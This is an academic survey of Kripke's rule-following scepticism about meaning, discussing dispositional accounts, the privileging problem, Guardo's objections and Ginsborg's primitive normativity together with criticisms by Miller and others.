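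Randolph Clarke rejected Choi's position in papers of 2008 and 2010, and several others, including Fara, have criticised it. Lewis had already taken the opposite view in 1997. On his revised analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. The enchanted glass has such a property, its molecular structure. It also has the enchantment, which would combine with a blow to prevent the glass from breaking. Lewis accepts that the glass therefore has two dispositions, one to break when struck and one not to.

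Lewis's analysis seems to help Martin and Heil. Some sums would take Jones two hundred years to work out. She now has some bodily condition that enables her to add column by column. If she kept it for two hundred years and had enough paper, she would presumably reach the answer, and Lewis's analysis allows us to suppose that she keeps it for as long as the job takes. On this analysis, then, she seems to have a disposition to give the answer, with ageing as the internal fink.

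The duplicate test assumes that a thing has a disposition only if some duplicate has it without complications, so it does not settle whether the enchanted glass is fragile. Still, most people would not call the glass fragile, and it is awkward for a theory of meaning to depend on calling it that.

### The privileging problem

Handfield and Bird doubt that Lewis's double dispositions make sense, but they grant them for the sake of argument. On that assumption, Jones is disposed both to answer the two-hundred-year sum correctly and to wither and decay before she could finish. Asked for 189 + 277, she is disposed to answer 466. But if a persistently poor memory makes her drop the first carry, she is also disposed to answer 456.

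On the simplest account of rule-following, a speaker follows a rule if she is disposed to answer in accordance with it. Jones now has a disposition that fits addition and another that fits a function with the value 456, so on this account she follows both rules, and her answer is both wrong and right. Handfield and Bird call this "a pyrrhic victory" for Martin and Heil, who have secured the disposition they wanted along with many they did not want. Martin and Heil need a principled reason for saying that one of these dispositions fixes what Jones means while the others only interfere with it. Handfield and Bird name this the privileging problem.

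Jones's tendency to forget is obviously the interfering one if we assume that she is trying to add. Someone who thought she meant the function with the value 456 would say instead that her inclination to carry was the interfering one, and that it happened not to operate this time.

A more promising answer appeals to the part of Jones that does the adding. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display and memory can't add two fifty-digit numbers. But this seems to be due to the display and memory, because the processor would add whatever numbers they could supply. To extend the calculator's range, an engineer would replace those parts and leave the processor alone. If some component of Jones's nervous system works like the processor, the limits of her memory are outside that component, as the sorcerer is outside the glass, and can count as masks. Martin and Heil do distinguish between a thing's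 overall dispositional condition and the components of that condition.

Handfield and Bird raise several difficulties:

- Every part of a brain is organic matter that decays. The component would not last two hundred years either, so it has an internal fink of its own.
- People answer questions, and components of brains do not. Without memory, a component might do no more than add one digit to another, with a carry if there is one. To get from there to the addition of long numbers, one has to bring memory back in.
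- Someone still has to say why the processor fixes what the calculator computes, and not the processor together with the memory, which has a different disposition.

The second difficulty is less serious for a theorist who starts from single steps, as Warren does, since Jones can keep her place on paper. The third seems the most important because, as with Boghossian's wire, a maker's purpose can settle the question for a calculator but not for Jones. Picking out a set of *properties* instead of a physical part does not help. Jones has a certain arrangement of neurons, regardless of what they are made of, but she also has a larger set of properties that includes both this arrangement and a body that decays. The larger set fits another rule, which is to give the sum when the numbers are small or fairly large, and otherwise to get sick and die.

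Handfield and Bird allow that the problem may have a solution. Psychologists who divide the mind into modules face a similar problem, and future neuropsychology or evolutionary accounts of function might provide grounds for choosing. But Handfield and Bird complained in 2008 that they knew of no defender of dispositions who had tried to solve it.

### Why the sober answers should count

Warren (2020) tried to specify which dispositions fix meaning, choosing general and stable dispositions in normal situations. Guardo (2022), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, argues that this choice still lacks a justification. His version of the problem, which develops remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi, does not require finks. Suppose that Jones is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 when sober and 115 when drunk. She has both dispositions now, and they don't conflict, just as a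 person can be disposed to grant a favour when asked politely and to refuse it when asked rudely. Warren says that the sober disposition fixes her meaning, and Guardo asks why it does so rather than the drunk one.

Guardo allows that Warren's chosen dispositions may match addition perfectly. But he thinks Warren has established at most that "plus" means addition if those dispositions fix its meaning. Even a theorist willing to conclude that everybody means some strange function by "plus" would need a reason to consult these dispositions rather than others.

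Guardo argues that this demand is fair, even though nobody asks chemists what entitles H2O to be water. Chemists could answer that being H2O explains why water freezes at 0°C and becomes less dense as it does so. A dispositionalist should similarly be able to explain why "125" is correct and "115" is not. Saying that the sober dispositions count because they produce the right answers would be circular, since which answers are right depends on what "plus" means, and that was supposed to depend on which dispositions count.

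Guardo thinks an appeal to ideal conditions does no better. Like Boghossian in his Volkswagen example, he requires the relevant dispositions to rest on what the speaker is actually like, which rules out answers that Jones would give only with a vastly larger brain. Answers that she would give with a long life and unlimited paper may pass this test, but some speakers would still make the same mistakes under those conditions. If a theorist found a third set of conditions under which speakers would give only sums, the theorist would have to explain why that set was the ideal one.

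Guardo also considers the conditions in which people usually speak. To deal with gigantic sums, the dispositionalist would have to add Warren's composite dispositions, which Guardo thinks are hardly dispositions at all. To have one is just to have the simpler dispositions for the steps, as someone might own the bricks for a house but no house. He sees no reason why a composite disposition should outweigh a disposition to complete a sum and give some other answer. The comparison with bricks is a little unfair to Warren, because Jones's steps are already connected by the fact that finishing one column brings her to the next.

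A dispositionalist might also point to corrections, as Blackburn did. When Jones is sober she takes back the answers she gave when drunk, but she does not usually take back her sober answers after a night's drinking. One can describe this difference without saying what she means, and it gives some reason to treat the drunken answers as the deviant ones. But Guardo could ask why a later answer should have authority over an earlier one.

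### A function that changes with time

In 2023 Guardo added a dilemma, aimed at Martin and Heil as well as Warren. It uses a function called *grus*. In the past, x grus y was the sum of x and y, but now it is always 5. Suppose, impossibly, that people had already answered every "plus" question and had given the sum each time. Their answers would fit grus as well as addition, and would have manifested every disposition they had for answering "plus" questions. Guardo infers that these dispositions cannot distinguish addition from grus, because even their full manifestation cannot.

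A defender will say that Jones is disposed to answer 125 at any time, including now and next year. Guardo doubts that dispositions specify dates in this way. On her fiftieth birthday Jones will no doubt be disposed to answer 125, but it doesn't follow that she is now disposed to answer 125 on that day. If she is, he argues, some state of hers must represent her fiftieth birthday, and the sceptic can ask what makes it represent that day and not her wedding day.

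The second half of the dilemma looks weak. In Handfield and Bird's example, a body can be disposed to decay within two hundred years without having to represent that period. Jones's disposition could likewise cover next year because it does not vary with the date. The first half is harder to assess, because it depends on whether a present disposition can concern later occasions or whether Jones merely keeps acquiring new dispositions of the same kind. We can't tell which is right from the way people ordinarily talk about fragile glasses.

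### Dispositions without correct answers

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the dispositions which fix meaning must also determine which answers are correct. Guardo (2025) gives up that assumption in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*. He accepts the sceptic's conclusion that there is no such thing as intending something by a word, and therefore that no standards of correctness govern its use, but he denies that this would make communication impossible. He proposes that meaning is a matter of agreement between people's dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, of the stability of her own dispositions.

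The privileging problem loses its force here. Guardo observed in 2022 that the argument does not threaten dispositional theories that dispense with objective facts about meaning. On such theories nothing makes 466 correct, so no disposition has to. If Jones answers 456, her answer differs from her neighbours' and probably from her own on other days, but they can still understand one another as long as this happens rarely. Martin and Heil wanted to say that she had got the sum wrong by the standard of what she herself meant, but on Guardo's view there is no such standard.

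## Dispositions joined to a sense of what is appropriate

Guardo's 2025 proposal keeps dispositions but gives up standards of correctness, whereas Hannah Ginsborg wants to keep both. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she proposes that someone who means addition by "plus" is disposed to give sums and also takes each answer to be appropriate when giving it. This sense of appropriateness is her reply to the normativity objection, which Blackburn left unanswered when he conceded that dispositions can't explain faithfulness to a rule. How much of a reply the objection needs depends on what Kripke meant by saying that Jones *should* answer 125.

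### Three ways to read "should"

Philosophers have understood the claim that meaning is normative in at least three ways:

- Meaning imposes duties. If Jones means addition by "plus", she ought to answer 125, whatever she wants or intends.
- Meaning bears on what to do only given one's intentions. If Jones means addition and intends to keep to what she meant, she should answer 125.
- Meaning makes answers correct or incorrect. If Jones means addition, 125 is correct and 5 is not, and nothing follows about what she has reason to say.

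Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss read Kripke as claiming that meaning involves duties, and they reject that claim. Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, presents the case that they and others make as a dilemma about the word "ought". If "ought" means that a speaker has good reason to use a word in a certain way, a dispositionalist can accept that people usually ought to call green things "green", since it is honest and it is convenient to talk as one's neighbours do. Those reasons have no bearing on what it is for "green" to mean green. If "green" ought to apply to green things only in the sense that it is true of them, a dispositionalist can accept that too, because truth, as David Papineau puts it, is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car.

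Ginsborg seems right to deny that meaning imposes duties. If Jones answers 5 to tease a child, she may be unkind, but she hasn't broken an obligation that she took on by meaning addition. She still means addition, because otherwise the joke wouldn't work. Daniel Whiting defends a weaker view, on which meaning gives a speaker some reason to use a word in a certain way, though other considerations can outweigh it. Ginsborg doesn't think that meaning gives even this kind of reason.

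Kripke may never have believed in such duties. His sentence on page 37 includes the condition that the speaker intends to accord with her past meaning. Miller and Sultanescu, who attended his 2021 seminar at the City University of New York, report in the notes to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that he said he had only the conditional kind of prescription in mind. According to *Was Wittgenstein a Normativist about Meaning?*, Martin Kusch even reads Kripke as firmly rejecting the claim that meaning is normative.

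The arguments against duties don't affect the conditional claim, but it is less clear why that claim should trouble a dispositionalist. Many ordinary facts support conditional advice. If Jones's train leaves at nine and she intends to catch it, she should be at the station by nine. Likewise, if she was disposed last year to answer 125 and intends to answer as she was then disposed to, she should answer 125. Claudine Verheggen holds that natural facts have such implications only by accident, whereas facts about meaning have them essentially. A dispositionalist can ask why a disposition to use a word couldn't also have them essentially.

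Correctness is the remaining way to understand Kripke's "should". Boghossian argued in 1989 that the existence of correct and incorrect uses was itself a difficulty for dispositional accounts, but he later decided that having truth conditions is not obviously normative. If the "should" amounts only to correctness, the normativity objection adds nothing to the objections from finitude and error.

Guardo bases a stronger objection on the idea of acting on a rule. In *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, he claims that whatever fixes the correct use of a sentence must be able to motivate a speaker's use of it. A speaker can know without inference what motivates her, but she can't know in that way about dispositions she has never manifested, and every dispositional account relies on some of these. So, Guardo concludes, dispositions don't fix correct use. The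 argument looks valid, but its premise about motivation is open to doubt. If Jones needed guidance on what to say before she could mean anything, that guidance would itself need a meaning, and the regress from "plus" to "count" would begin again. Barry Stroud rejects the demand for guidance for this reason. Ginsborg follows him and looks for a sense in which meaning is normative without providing speakers with instructions.

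### Fitting what came before

Kripke assumes (p. 11) that Jones is entitled to be confident that she should now say 125 only if she knows what she meant. Ginsborg denies this. Jones and the sceptic agree about her past answers, such as 5 to "2 plus 3" and 12 to "7 plus 5". Ginsborg holds that 125 is the appropriate way to continue from those answers, whatever Jones meant, and even if she meant nothing. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*: a response is appropriate to what went before, and its appropriateness does not depend on a rule recognised beforehand.

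Ginsborg's main example is a child who can recite the numerals into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. The child learned this by copying other people, much as children learn to count by ones. After 38 and 40, she says 42 without hesitation, although she has never heard this part of the sequence or doesn't remember it. Someone asks whether she shouldn't have said 43. She can't reply that she was adding two, because she may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" But she may well be surprised and insist that 42 comes next or that it fits. Ginsborg takes this at face value and holds that the child is claiming, without basing the claim on a rule, that 42 is what she ought to say.

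In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg reads one of Wittgenstein's examples in the same way. A pupil who has been writing out the even numbers writes 1004 after 1000. He goes wrong because this step does not accord with what he did before, and Ginsborg thinks we can say so without mentioning any rule that he or his teachers had in mind.

A parrot might learn to say "green" from a trainer who shows it green things that all happen to be opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will go on to say "green" when shown a translucent green cup or a green apple. The training did not settle that it would do so, but the parrot has an innate tendency to go on from such training in a way that tracks greenness. Ginsborg gives the same kind of explanation of why the child says 42 and not 43. On her account, the child's natural tendencies lead her to say 42, and she finds that it fits because they do, rather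 than saying it because she sees that it fits. Unlike the parrot, though, the child has a sense that her response is appropriate.

One could object that the child merely looks forward to an adult's approval, or that she already grasps the rule "add two" but can't put it into words. Ginsborg admits that she can't definitively rule out either possibility, and that she prefers her own description mainly because it offers an answer to the sceptic. But she also has an argument from learning. If the child needs the rule in order to count by twos, then counting by twos can't be how she comes to grasp it. And if the child counts as the parrot says "green", it is unclear why getting better at counting should bring her any closer to grasping a rule. Saying that she is following the rule "do the same as before" would not help, because the sceptic could then ask whether by "same" she meant "quame", where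 doing the quame requires saying 43.

### What the sense of fit adds to a disposition

On Ginsborg's account, Jones's meaning addition by "plus" consists in this:

*She is disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum and, in giving each answer, to take it as appropriate in light of her past uses of "plus".*

Suppose Jones forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57. On the simple account, she has failed to do what she was disposed to do. The same is true of salt that fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated, yet nobody thinks the salt has made a mistake. On Ginsborg's account, Jones has also failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make 115 a mistake. This normativity is slight. If Jones means addition today, that places no requirement on what she says tomorrow and gives her no reason to say anything. It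 only makes it intelligible to call her answers correct or mistaken. Ginsborg can therefore agree with Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss that meaning imposes no duties.

Ginsborg's companion paper *Inside and Outside Language* (2011) supports the extra requirement with a case adapted from Wittgenstein. A builder shouts "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. Because of a psychological peculiarity, the sound simply causes the assistant to fetch one, and he is aware of this. Intuitively, he does not understand the word, however reliable he is. Ginsborg thinks he would respond with understanding if he also took bringing a slab to be the fitting response to the shout.

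The assistant does seem to understand nothing in the first version of the story. It is less clear whether the assistant understands anything in the second. A hypnotist who could make someone fetch slabs could presumably also make fetching them feel appropriate, and one might hesitate to say that this had taught the subject a word.

### Correct but not appropriate

An answer can be correct without being appropriate. Suppose that Jones means quus without realising it. When asked for 68 + 57, she is disposed to say 5 and to find that answer fitting. Given what she means, 5 is correct and 125 would be a mistake. But Ginsborg maintains that 125 is still the appropriate way to go on from her past sums, which all involved numbers below 57.

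Ginsborg's account would be circular if "appropriate" meant "correct", because she explains meaning partly in terms of taking answers to be appropriate, and she holds that answers can be correct or mistaken only if the word has a meaning. So she contrasts appropriate responses with all responses that aren't appropriate, including those that aren't mistakes. If the builder's assistant sneezes at the shout of "Slab!", the sneeze is not appropriate to the shout, but he hasn't misunderstood an order. Similarly, the child who says 42 must deny that 43 is appropriate, but she can leave open whether another child who says 43 has made a mistake or is just saying a word at random.

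Ginsborg thinks that a real person could come to mean quus only by explicit stipulation, not in the way Jones does in this story. But someone who stipulates that "*" stands for quus would answer 5 because of the stipulation, and would not take 5 to be primitively appropriate to her earlier answers. The account therefore applies only to words like "plus" and "green", which people can learn to use meaningfully in the way children learn a first language.

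Ginsborg's account is also only partly reductive. To take an answer as appropriate, Jones must be able to think something like "this is appropriate to that", and the sceptic will ask what makes this a thought about what is appropriate rather than "quappropriate". Ginsborg replies that Jones is not following an earlier instruction to go on appropriately, so it doesn't matter what Jones used to mean by "appropriate". She adds that grasping appropriateness, unlike grasping addition or green, does not seem to depend on being able to extend a word to new cases. These replies have some force against a doubt about Jones's past. But the sceptic eventually extends the doubt to the present, and there Ginsborg accepts one attitude whose content she does not explain. Stroud, who thinks that nobody can explain meaning without already relying on notions like meaning, could ask why explanation should stop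 at this attitude and not at meaning itself.

### The child who says 43

A second child might go from 40 to 43 and be just as sure that 43 fits. Siding with the first child then seems arbitrary. Ginsborg replies that the two cases differ because 42 is appropriate and 43 is not. She offers no principle that the second child would have to accept, and she doesn't think she needs one. She compares her position to Bernard Williams's view of ethics, on which people can remain committed to giving every human being equal consideration even though no neutral argument rules out competing outlooks.

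Ginsborg says much the same about a cleverer rival continuation. A child continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128 and insists that this is the right way to go on. All eight numbers are neighbours of Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two (3, 7, 31, 127 and so on). The child may be a genius, but Ginsborg thinks the child has to explain why 30 comes next, whereas a child who says 10 doesn't have to explain that answer.

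A sceptic will object that this assumes what is in dispute. Ginsborg replies by examining Kripke's argument about such sequences (p. 18). Kripke infers that no number is the uniquely appropriate one to say after 2, 4, 6, 8 from the fact that indefinitely many rules fit the sequence. This follows only if a number must conform to a rule to be appropriate, and Kripke gives no argument for that. The criticism is fair, but it gives no positive reason to believe that 42 is appropriate, and Ginsborg's only support for that is that nearly everyone finds it so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts in a 2022 essay that explanation has to stop somewhere. She would stop at basic human inclinations to find it fitting for one thing to follow another, whereas John McDowell would stop at meaning and rule-following themselves.

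### Knowing how to go on

In papers of 2018 and 2024, Ginsborg argues that Kripke's sceptic is first of all attacking Jones's knowledge. Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, sets out the argument as she understands it, roughly as follows:

1. If Jones does not know that she meant addition, she does not know that 125 accords with her past uses of "plus".
2. She can't justify the claim that she meant addition, so she does not know it.
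3. So she does not know that 125 accords with her past uses.
4. To mean something by a word, a speaker must know how to use it in accordance with her past uses.
5. So Jones means nothing by "plus".

Primitive normativity allows Ginsborg to reject step 1. Miller defends the usual view, that Kripke talks about knowledge only to dramatise a question about what the facts are. He points to Kripke's remark (p. 21) that not even an omniscient God could establish which function Jones meant. This is strong evidence for Miller's reading, since God would not share Jones's difficulty in finding things out. Miller also argues that primitive normativity fails as a reply on either reading, for three reasons.

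One problem is that people don't remember their past uses. Hardly anyone could list the sums she did yesterday, let alone all those she heard from parents and teachers, which Ginsborg also counts as part of the history. Miller asks how Jones could know what accords with a history she can't recall. Ginsborg could perhaps reply that past uses shape what a speaker finds fitting even if she doesn't remember them, just as training can shape a parrot's responses without the parrot remembering it. That would explain Jones's confidence, but it would not obviously give her knowledge of what accords with her past uses.

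Miller next objects that no two speakers have the same history, so it is puzzling that the same answer should be appropriate for both. This seems the weakest of his objections, since the same answer can fit different histories. If one child has counted by twos from 2 to 40 and another from 20 to 40, 42 is the appropriate next number for both.

He also observes that real histories contain slips. A child might have counted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. It is not clear that 42 still fits, and if we discount the 15 as a mistake, we seem to be relying on the rule "add two". Ginsborg could answer that 15 did not fit the numbers before it, so we can set it aside without mentioning a rule. This answer is less convincing if the child slips early or often, because there is then no error-free stretch of counting for the slips to depart from.

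Adrian Haddock, in a 2012 response to Ginsborg, and Miller, in a 2019 paper, also discuss the requirement that what a speaker means should guide her and justify her answers. Ginsborg's account does not meet it, because Jones's sense of fit accompanies her answers without directing them. In 2011 Ginsborg allowed that readers who thought Kripke insisted on justification could treat her version of the objection as a sympathetic reconstruction. In *Going on as one ought* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), she agrees that he did. For Kripke, Jones must be able to cite the fact that she meant addition to show that she is going on as she ought. Ginsborg argues that this distorts Wittgenstein's idea about knowing how to go on, and that Wittgenstein's version is better. The threat of a regress gives her some reason to think so.

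### Whether a sense of fit picks out addition

None of this shows that Jones means addition and not the redefined quus, which differs from addition only for numbers beyond her reach. Miller and Sultanescu object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a pattern of answers a speaker ought to give, like a pattern of answers she does give, is consistent with more than one meaning. Every answer Jones gives and finds fitting is the value of both functions, and where she can give no answer, she has none to find fitting. If Ginsborg appeals to Jones's dispositions to settle the matter, she inherits the problems of dispositional accounts. Miller and Sultanescu refer to Verheggen (2015) and Miller (2019) for more on this difficulty, and Sultanescu also wrote about Ginsborg's account in 2021.

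Ginsborg says that Jones has an infinite disposition, covering every possible "plus" question, and that Jones is disposed to regard each correct answer as correct. She doesn't defend these claims in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*. She assumes there that the finitude and error objections can be answered, and refers to *Inside and Outside Language* for the reasons.

In that paper she replies that both objections depend on the demand for guidance. If what Jones means has to guide her answers, then someone who doesn't yet understand "sum" must be able to work out which answers to give from a description of her disposition. So the description can't use the word "sum", and it can't define ideal conditions as those in which Jones gives the sum. Ginsborg argues that such circularity is harmless once we drop the demand. We call a glass fragile even though we can't fully specify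 the conditions in which it breaks without saying that they are the ones in which it breaks. In the same way, Jones can be disposed to give the sum even though some numbers are too large for her to add. Someone who regularly forgets to carry can also have this disposition, just as salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though a strong electric field may prevent it.

Ginsborg is right that a theorist may use the concept of addition in describing Jones. A biologist can say that a bird sings at dawn without assuming that the bird has the concept of dawn. But the sceptic can use the concept of quaddition in the same way, and say that Jones is disposed to give the quum under the conditions in which she gives it. For numbers too large for her to add, the form of the description gives us no reason to prefer addition to quaddition. Boghossian's objection to the comparison with glass also applies,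 however we describe the disposition.

The reply to the error objection faces the privileging problem, because Ginsborg has to treat forgetting to carry as mere interference. The sense of fit does little to mark out the answers that count, since a slip usually seems right at the time. Jones presumably finds 115 fitting as she writes it, and Smith finds 28 fitting whenever someone asks her for 19 + 19. Jones would probably withdraw 115 if she checked her work. That is a reason to count it as a mistake, but it is Blackburn's reason, and it does not depend on her having a sense of fit.
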